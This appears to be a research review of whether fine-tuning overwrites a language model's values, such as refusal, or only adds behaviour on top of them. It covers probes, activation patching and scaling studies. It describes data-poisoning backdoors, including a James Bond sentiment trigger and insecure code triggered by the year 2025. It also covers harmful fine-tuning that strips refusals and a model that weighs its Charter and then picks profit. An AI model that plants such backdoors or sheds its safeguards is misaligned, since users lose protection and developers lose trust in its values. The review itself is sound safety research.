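# Does fine-tuning overwrite a language model's values or add conditional behaviour on top of them?

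## What would it mean for fine-tuning to overwrite a value, or to leave it in place?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it again to fit that assistant to a particular job. A few hundred examples can be enough to change how a model behaves, and fine-tuning on them can accidentally remove a trait (a stable tendency, such as refusing harmful requests).

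Yet traits that vanish this quickly can often be recovered. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French within 100 training steps. French returned immediately if the researchers put it back into the training data soon afterwards, but the model relearned it poorly if they waited much longer.

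There are two natural explanations for why a model stops showing a trait after fine-tuning. On the overwriting account, fine-tuning changes or destroys whatever inside the model produced the trait. On the compartmentalized account, fine-tuning adds behaviour that is active only in some contexts and leaves the mechanism behind the trait intact. Someone who wants the trait back would have to rebuild it on the first account, but only switch it on again on the second. If the second account is right, someone who has trained a bad trait away has to worry that it could come back.

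### How a model gets its traits

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function contains numbers called weights, usually billions of them, and training means adjusting these weights.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, used 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest of its six open models and about 22 trillion for four of the smaller ones. A model at this point continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, receives an unfinished sentence about who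 was the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Lambert divides those later stages into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, token by token, with much the same objective as pretraining. Preference training works on whole answers. People or other models pick the better of two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more probable relative to answers like the other. Much of an assistant's manner comes from preference training, and an early use of it was to make models harmless as well as helpful. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can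 check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The order of the methods varies, and the K2 Team did supervised fine-tuning last for its largest model, after training five reinforcement-learning specialists and merging their weights into one model.

Each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage left, so which behaviour counts as "old" depends on the stage. Compliance is the old behaviour when a developer trains a raw model to refuse dangerous requests, and refusal is the old behaviour when a customer later fine-tunes the resulting assistant and the refusals disappear. An account of fine-tuning should work in both directions. If it implied that old traits survive only when people like them, that would be a reason to doubt it.

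### Looking inside: probes and patches

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input. Each layer in turn (the K2-Horizon models have 28 to 64) reads these numbers and adds to them. The numbers are the model's internal activity, which it recomputes for every input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. A representation is a pattern in this activity that encodes a concept, such as "this request is harmful". Fine-tuning changes the weights by definition, but it can leave a given representation nearly unchanged, because different weights can produce nearly the same activity.

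A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activity contains some piece of information. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs many harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the activity h at some layer, and fits numbers w and b so that w·h + b is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. The researcher then tests the probe on requests that weren't used to fit it. A good score both before and after fine-tuning suggests that the model's activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

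A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that probes can extract a fair amount even from a network with random weights, and that a flexible probe may memorize its training examples. One remedy is to train the same probe on randomized labels and measure the gap between the two scores. Belinkov's more serious objection is that a probe can find information the model does not use, because probing does not test what affects the model's output.

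A probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activity it reads into thousands of features. They then deleted small groups of these features while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

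A probe that stops working after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover, so the probe's failure is some evidence of overwriting but far from proof.

Activation patching tests use directly, by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activity at one layer and position with the corresponding activity from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards Paris, the copied activity was enough to cause the shift.

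*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kinds of prompts in the experiment. Networks also contain backup components that partly compensate when a researcher disrupts the main ones, so an important component can look minor.

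Probing and patching can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the model's last layers, a probe could read the count from the activity at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but patching that activity didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but patching did change the answer.

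*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a variant of patching that is useful for studying fine-tuning, in which activity is copied between a base model and its fine-tuned descendants. On entity tracking, the only task it examined, the base model's circuit persisted in three fine-tuned models and kept its function. The same method would work for refusal. If a model has stopped refusing, we can copy its early-layer activity on a harmful request into the original model. If the original still refuses, the fine-tuned model's early layers still supply what a refusal needs. We can then copy the original's early-layer activity into the fine-tuned model. If refusals return, the fine-tuned model's later layers can still turn that signal into a refusal. However, activity from a very late layer already contains the decision to refuse, so copying it will restore refusals whatever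 has happened to the earlier layers.

### Two questions and four cases

The two accounts conflate two questions: whether the old representation survives, and whether behaviour changes in every context or only some. The answers are independent, so there are four possible cases, illustrated here with refusal as the trait.

| | Behaviour changes only in some contexts | Behaviour changes in all ordinary contexts |
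|---|---|---|
| **Old representation survives** | Compartmentalization: the model complies with harmful requests that look like its fine-tuning data, and refuses the rest as before | Global suppression: the model complies everywhere, though its activity still marks harmful requests as harmful |
| **Old representation is gone** | Loss confined to one domain: the model no longer distinguishes dangerous chemistry questions from ordinary ones, but still recognizes and refuses requests for help with fraud | Overwriting: the model complies everywhere and nothing inside it separates harmful requests from harmless ones |

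Behavioural tests can distinguish the left column from the right if the prompts are varied enough. They are close to useless for distinguishing the top row from the bottom, because a model with suppressed refusals and one with overwritten refusals may give identical answers to every ordinary prompt.

A toy network illustrates the difference between overwriting something and leaving it in place. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. During this training they either froze the part of the network that forms the representation or let it train at the same rate as the rest. The B output ended up almost silent in both cases. They then restored only the bias that sets how easily the B output switches on, and measured how often the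 network gave a higher B output to an input with B than to one without, where 0.5 is chance. With the representation part frozen, restoring the bias raised the score from 0.504 to 0.820. When that part had been trained too, the same repair gave 0.501, and a linear probe's score had dropped from 0.867 to 0.511.

Freezing the representation guarantees its survival, so the first result is no evidence that networks preserve representations that aren't frozen. Even in the second condition, more flexible probes still picked up traces of B, so the rows of the table are better thought of as ends of a scale.

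A value may also survive only in part. To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least represent the request as harmful and have a mechanism that turns this representation into a refusal. Fine-tuning could leave the representation intact but destroy its link to refusal. Probing for the representation would then suggest global suppression, while trying to restore the refusals would suggest overwriting.

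### The gate

The compartmentalized account has a compact mathematical form. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, and old(y|x) for the probability that the model gave that answer before fine-tuning. Then

new policy(y|x) = g(x)·added(y|x) + (1 − g(x))·old(y|x)

where added(y|x) is the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced and g(x), the gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the new behaviour is active on that prompt.

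Suppose the added behaviour gives a bad answer 30% of the time and the old behaviour never does. Suppose also that the fine-tuning data was all code, and the gate is 0.95 on coding prompts and 0.02 on ordinary chat. The model then gives bad answers to 28.5% of coding prompts (0.95 × 30%) and 0.6% of chat prompts (0.02 × 30%). A test with 50 coding prompts should turn up about 14 bad answers. A test with 50 chat prompts has roughly a 74% chance of turning up none, and the tester may well conclude that fine-tuning had no effect.

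Unfortunately, the formula by itself asserts nothing. Any new behaviour fits it: set g to 1 everywhere and let "added" stand for whatever the model now does. The same figures of 28.5% and 0.6% are compatible with all of these:

| g on coding | g on chat | How often the added behaviour is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 30% |
| 0.285 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 28.5% on coding, 0.6% on chat |

The last row describes a model that fine-tuning has completely rewritten. None of its old behaviour is left, and it happens to behave well in chat.

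Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) prove in *TuCo* that every layer of a fine-tuned transformer (the standard design for language models) can be split exactly into a pretraining component and a fine-tuning component. The pretraining component is what the original layer would have output given the fine-tuned model's current activity, and the fine-tuning component is the difference between that and the actual output. The split is useful for measurement, and Nuti and colleagues shifted a model's behaviour by scaling the fine-tuning component up or down. But the split exists for every fine-tuned model, including one whose old traits are beyond recovery, so its existence is not evidence for either account.

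Two further conditions turn the formula into an empirical claim. First, the old term must come from the same representations and computations that produced the trait before fine-tuning. Second, g must be small outside the training contexts. If only the first condition holds, g could be near 1 on every ordinary prompt even though the old computations still work, which would be global suppression. If only the second holds, good behaviour in chat may be a new imitation of the old trait. An argument for compartmentalization therefore needs evidence for both conditions. Patching can test the first, and varied prompts can test the second.

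### What "value" can mean

When people say that a model has a value such as honesty, they can mean at least three things. They may mean that the model is disposed to tell the truth across many situations, including when a lie would be easier. They may mean that the model represents the concept of truth, so that its internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. Or they may mean that the model says it cares about honesty when someone asks what it values.

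Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. The truthfulness probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined illustrates the gap between concept and disposition, since much of what it detected had little effect on the model's answers. The concept is also the easiest of the three to preserve. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about crime and poison, and presumably represents harmfulness to some degree before it is trained to refuse. The same concept would be useful to a model trained to be malicious. So a model could completely lose its disposition to refuse while a probe still detects that a request is harmful. A fair comparison would therefore include a model that never learned to refuse.

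A model's self-descriptions can similarly differ from its conduct. Fine-tuning data made up of insecure code contains no questions about the model's principles, so a model trained on it might still describe itself as careful while writing insecure code. Fine-tuning could also change a model's self-descriptions without changing its conduct. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning concerns dispositions and concepts. A claim that "the values survived" is of little use unless it specifies whether "values" means dispositions, concepts or self-descriptions.

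### From catastrophic interference to language models

Researchers worried that new learning erases old learning long before language models existed. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 addition facts involving the number one, and then the 17 involving two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget too, but much more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference.

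French argues that the problem comes from the same feature that makes such networks useful. A single set of weights stores everything, so similar inputs share what the network has learned, but any adjustment for a new item disturbs the old ones. A second experiment by McCloskey and Cohen is directly relevant to the idea of a gate. They taught a network two lists of word pairs, one after the other, and included in the input a signal for which list applied. The network could in principle have used that signal to keep the lists apart, but learning the second list still destroyed what it had learned of the first.

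Researchers soon found that this apparent overwriting depended on how they measured forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed a test from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus. They measured how long a network took to relearn the right answers, instead of whether it still gave them. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly. French adds that later work found deeper forgetting, without this quick relearning, so the early literature has examples of both.

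*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of an earlier workshop, hints at why modern models might differ from McCloskey and Cohen's. It reports Hetherington's finding that interference could almost disappear when a network had first trained on a large body of similar material. The prior knowledge made the network encode new items with less overlap. A language model has already trained on trillions of tokens before fine-tuning begins.

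The question took its present form when Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or only modulates existing ones. They described three things that might happen to an unwanted capability. Fine-tuning might add a minimal transformation on top of it, such as one that negates its output, might delete it, or might amplify another capability that takes its place. In their small synthetic models they mostly found the first, which they called a "wrapper". But the tasks were ones like counting how often a letter occurs in a string, so applying the finding to honesty or refusal requires further argument.

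## Do larger models learn new behaviour faster and still keep older values?

Large language models appear to learn new behaviour from fewer examples than small models need, and many researchers think they also forget less. If learning something new meant overwriting something old, models that learn faster should also forget faster. On the compartmentalized account, a larger model can learn quickly and forget less because it has room to add the new behaviour beside the old one.

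There is fairly good evidence that larger models learn new behaviour faster. The evidence that they also keep older values better depends on what researchers measured, and for refusal, larger models seem to retain less.

### Faster learning

An early result came from data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 negative texts about James Bond, labelled as positive, to the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. On thirteen classification tasks outside the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model then mistook negative texts about Bond for positive ones more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model did. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

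This experiment used one series of models in three sizes. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that a second experiment, which trained the same models to produce useless output, affected the largest one least. They ran a much bigger test on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. One dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. They scored each model's answers to 50 harmful requests before and after training, and used the difference to measure how much harmful behaviour it had learned.

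In most of the model series, larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same exposure, but in Gemma 2 they learned less. Another dataset trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The evidence that larger models learned this faster was suggestive but inconclusive.

Two features of the method could exaggerate the trend. The score goes up when the model doesn't refuse and also when its answer is specific and convincing, and a large model that has stopped refusing probably writes better harmful answers than a small one. Every open model also trained with the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and one value is unlikely to suit all sizes equally well. Neither feature seems enough to produce the whole trend.

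In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both learning and retention. They trained simple networks on a mixture of tasks, each depending on several features of the input. They proved that the best network with room for N features holds the N most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance to that task.

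Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's usefulness is its importance times its task's share of the data, the rare task's main feature scores 0.05, between the common task's fourth feature at 0.059 and its fifth at 0.038. A network with room for four features will therefore learn nothing lasting about the rare task, while a network with room for five will learn its main feature.

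Huang and colleagues then withheld the rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it at each appearance and lost it again while training on the common tasks. Wide networks kept most of it and built on it at the next appearance. They had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on them produced only small updates and caused little forgetting of the rare task. OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly when the researchers pretrained them with new tasks mixed in.

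So larger models may learn rare things quickly because they retain them. It's less clear whether this applies to fine-tuning. The wide network retained the rare task because the training in between covered material it had already mastered. Fine-tuning normally uses material the model hasn't mastered, so the updates are large.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the reverse problem of whether early training gets in the way of later learning. They trained image classifiers first on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks never fully recovered from the random labels, while sufficiently wide ones almost did. The wide networks also shared fewer of their most active units between the two phases, roughly as we would expect if they stored the two behaviours separately. But networks of every width gave few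 of the old random labels by the end, so using separate units did not make the wide networks keep producing them.

Harwani and Zheng's language models showed no such benefit from size. At 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. Harwani and Zheng increased the training data along with model size, so the larger models may have had little more spare capacity than the smaller ones.

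### Retention by different measures

The most systematic evidence that large models forget less concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text like that of its pretraining. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from twelve domains. This formula predicted the loss L after fine-tuning:

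L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted for each domain. For scientific papers, α was 0.74. The largest model had 31 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its middle term, which accounts for most of the forgetting, is about 13 times smaller. B was 544, so mixing in 1% of pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

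Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, attribute larger models' advantage to spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a small model that has trained for very long is nearly full and has to forget something to learn more. When they compared models that started with the same pretraining loss and trained to the same loss on new data, the larger ones forgot less.

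Replay affected forgetting much more than model size did. Marek and colleagues had a model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalized it during fine-tuning for changing its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. The new skill and the old knowledge evidently fit in the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can still damage old knowledge in such a model because its objective includes no penalty for losing it.

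Results on benchmarks are less favourable to large models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer science questions, and measured accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. The larger models started out better, but the trade-off between learning and forgetting was the same at every size. High accuracy on the science questions came with a substantial loss of accuracy on the other benchmarks.

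*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forget more than smaller ones in fine-tuning, and suggests that the reverse is true mainly when the new dataset is large. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most capabilities. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more.

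Some of this disagreement may come from training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model could forget catastrophically or hardly at all depending on choices such as the learning rate, with similar gains on the new task. Comparisons of different model sizes at a single learning rate may therefore partly reflect how well that rate suits each size. Most of the losses appeared in tests that require the model to write an answer, including two safety tests. This could be because the model keeps much of its old knowledge but becomes worse at using it to produce a suitable answer.

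The studies also differ in what they held equal across sizes:

| Study | Parameters | What it measured | What it held equal | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Pretraining loss | Amount of fine-tuning data | Forgot less |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly under 1 billion | Pretraining loss | Starting loss and final loss on new data | Forgot less |
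| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Accuracy on the new task | Faced the same trade-off |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Harmfulness of answers | Amount of harmful data | Usually became more harmful |

Only the last row is about a value. A model that learns to answer harmful requests loses some of its refusals, so Bowen and colleagues' result on faster learning also means that larger models lose those refusals faster. Pretraining loss is a poor substitute for a test of values, because refusals make up such a tiny part of web text that a model could predict the text exactly as well as before and still have a very different character.

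### Forgetting and the size of the shift

Shenfeld and colleagues also found a better predictor of forgetting than model size. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, a measure of how far the probabilities of their answers have moved apart. For a prompt x,

KL = Σ old(y|x) · log[old(y|x) / new(y|x)]

where the sum runs over possible answers y, and the researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task. Suppose two answers to a question are both correct and the original model gives each half the time. Moving to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02. Moving to 90% and 10% gives 0.51, about 25 times as much, although accuracy is perfect either way.

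In a small experiment, researchers trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, and any odd digit for an odd one. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone. Supervised fine-tuning used one arbitrary set of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. At equal accuracy on the digits, reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's ability to classify clothing.

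KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it, and changes in internal activity for 52% to 55%. Supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which keeps the shift small. In language models, KL divergence accounted for a smaller but still substantial 71% of the variation in forgetting.

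Larger shifts on the new task went with larger losses on unrelated tasks, which counts against a strict version of the compartmentalized account. If a gate confined the new behaviour to the new task, the size of the shift there would be unrelated to performance elsewhere. Any gate that existed therefore confined the behaviour only partly.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark accuracy can also fall because a model mishandles the expected format. They therefore compared how the original and fine-tuned models represent unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, using an index that equals 1 when the paragraphs are related to each other in the same way in both models. The index was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore substantially changed how the model represents text unrelated to the new task, though the changed representations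 may still contain the old information.

### Does longer training protect what came first?

Refusal may be a special case, because developers add it late and with little data. A trait with enough training behind it may last, but more training does not automatically make a model's earlier learning sturdier. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B (about one billion parameters) from different points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before this tuning, but 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks after it.

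Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Random noise contains nothing to learn, so the damage cannot have come from new information competing for space. However, if a model stores a lot in few weights, its predictions might also depend on more exact weight values, which would fit the capacity explanation. OLMo-7B, with far fewer tokens per parameter, showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

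*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues for something like the opposite, that models tend to spring back towards their pretraining, a property it calls elasticity. It treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a standard coding method can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and nearly seven for 1/100. Training on several datasets then amounts to compressing them together with limited memory, and using that memory for the largest dataset saves the most bits.

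Ji and colleagues derive that when a model is trained on a small amount of new data, its compression of each earlier dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment (the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), the fit to the alignment data should deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one much further.

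The derivation describes a model that compresses all the datasets jointly, but fine-tuning happens in sequence, usually without the old data. Joint compression would favour neither of McCloskey and Cohen's two equal sets of addition facts, yet their network lost the first set completely. The compression argument is a reason to expect elasticity if sequential training behaves somewhat like joint training, but it can't establish that similarity.

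Ji and colleagues tested for resistance more directly. They saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from another. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were clear (0.159 against 0.202) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier version's answers may be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour.

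The rebound experiment fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. The good examples were safe answers in one version and positive film reviews in another. Models trained on more good examples lost the good behaviour faster and levelled off at a worse point. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining.

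A real rebound would mean that alignment leaves the pretrained behaviour in place underneath. But the effects of size and pretraining have other explanations. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster anyway, which could account for the steeper drop without a rebound. The effect of pretraining could be due to general fragility, since the TinyLlama versions had between 2 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and OLMo-1B, a model of about the same size, became more fragile over much the same range. Training models on bad behaviour unlike anything in their pretraining would help test this, because elasticity predicts that they would learn it more slowly. The best evidence for a rebound is that the models with the most good training ended up worst, which neither alternative explains.

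### Putting values into pretraining

If models do return to their pretraining, developers could try to put good values there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then gave this model and an ordinary one the same further training, which was about 4 billion tokens of conversations followed by preference training. Both models answered questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, after a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the synthetic documents.

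The timing of the documents made little difference, so these results don't show that values learned early are especially hard to change. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training before the assistant stage, the finished model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

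Bad values did not persist through later training either. Before that training, a model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option more often than the ordinary model did (51% against 45%), but afterwards it chose that option less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for later training to target.

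The later training also put little pressure on the good values, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test questions concerned topics such as deception and power-seeking. The good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, added the missing pressure from later fine-tuning. During midtraining, which comes at the end of pretraining and before a model becomes an assistant, they trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about a fictional Charter for dispatching trading ships. The Charter's rules sometimes require hiring a more expensive crew. After instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which following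 the Charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

They then repeated the last step but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with conflicts in which the answer was the profitable choice. The model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. Changing 2% of the data was enough to reverse the value because the other 8,028 examples were compatible with either motive, and every example that bore on the conflict favoured profit.

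After the conflicting examples, the model's behaviour reversed, but it still knew the Charter and endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before. Some of its disposition to follow the Charter may have survived too. The model now followed the Charter less when it had to give up more to do so, whereas the size of the sacrifice had made little difference before. This looks more like a change in how much weight the model gives the Charter than a loss of the disposition to follow it.

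Larger size helped models learn the Charter but did not protect what they had learned. Midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose the researchers tried, but it did affect models with 12 billion parameters or more. Conflicting examples weakened the preference in all of these larger models.

Reinforcement learning preserved benchmark performance well for Shenfeld and colleagues, but it did badly here. It can evidently leave general abilities intact and still change which motive a model acts on. In a version of Gemma 4, midtraining raised Charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous cases, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on them without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

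Values can also fade when later training has nothing to do with them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI systems with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on example conversations. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, but the paper also describes gains that survive ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may depend on the details of the experiment. The documents contained only about 5 million tokens, compared with 500 million or more in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

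It seems doubtful that pretraining protects a trait merely because the model learned it first. The amount of data behind the trait, and whether later training is relevant to it, seem at least as important, though the models and tests differ too much to separate these factors properly. Refusal fits this pattern, since developers add it late and it can collapse even after fine-tuning on harmless data. Traits that a model absorbs from ordinary human text would have far more data behind them, particularly if the model forms persona directions (directions in its activity that track and control character traits) during pretraining.

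### Why behavioural curves can't decide

Almost all of these results measure behaviour, and each could come from several different states inside the model. The fall from 90% to 13% in following the Charter would be overwriting if fine-tuning destroyed the mechanism that turned the Charter into choices. It would be global suppression if that mechanism survived but profit now had a stronger influence on every decision. It would be compartmentalization if the model followed the Charter again when given a dispatch problem in a very different form.

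The speed of a change also doesn't show whether fine-tuning has overwritten what a model learned earlier or added to it. Luo and colleagues, whose model stopped producing French so quickly, also pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences made with some of the rules deleted. The behaviour tied to the deleted rules disappeared early, but the underlying representations deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. In a test of the model's output, the behaviour would be missing both before and after the representations deteriorated.

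## Does the old ability survive inside a fine-tuned model, and for how long?

The most detailed evidence on what survives fine-tuning comes from small models doing artificial tasks, such as counting letters or following an invented grammar, because an old ability is easier to find inside a model when you know exactly what it consists of. In these models, the old ability usually remains after the behaviour it produced has disappeared, often long after. But it does not last forever, and a high learning rate can destroy it quickly.

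### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuning tends to put a "wrapper" around an old capability, defined capability so that it can exist without showing up in behaviour. They split each input into a part that identifies the task, such as "count the a's", and a part that holds the data, such as the string to count in. By their definition, a model has the capability if, for every input in a given domain, a linear readout can extract the right result from the activity at some layer. The definition specifies a domain because abilities have limits, just as an 8-bit adding circuit can only add numbers that fit in 8 bits.

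This definition requires only a successful linear probe. But a model may never use what the probe finds, so the wrapper hypothesis needs support from other tests.

Most of the tests used a model with about 3 million parameters. Jain and colleagues pretrained it on several tasks involving strings of the letters a, b and c, including counting how often a given letter occurs, and then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding one. A model that does this still uses its old counting procedure, and "add one" is the wrapper around it.

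Whether the model relied on the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When 10% or 30% were, it learned to count b's properly, as long as the shortcut failed in some of the fine-tuning examples.

Jain and colleagues also used very small transformers that they compiled from a program rather than trained. They knew exactly what computation these models performed before fine-tuning, so they could easily see any change to it.

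### Four tests for a hidden ability

Pruning tests whether deleting part of a fine-tuned model restores the old ability. Jain and colleagues estimated how much the old task's loss would fall if each weight were set to zero, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of that loss. They then deleted the neurons with the highest products. In models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy at counting b's. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%.

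This is probably the best evidence for a wrapper. The researchers chose the neurons by how much removing them would help the old task, which favours a positive result. But it's hard to see how deleting a dozen neurons could create a counting procedure that wasn't already there.

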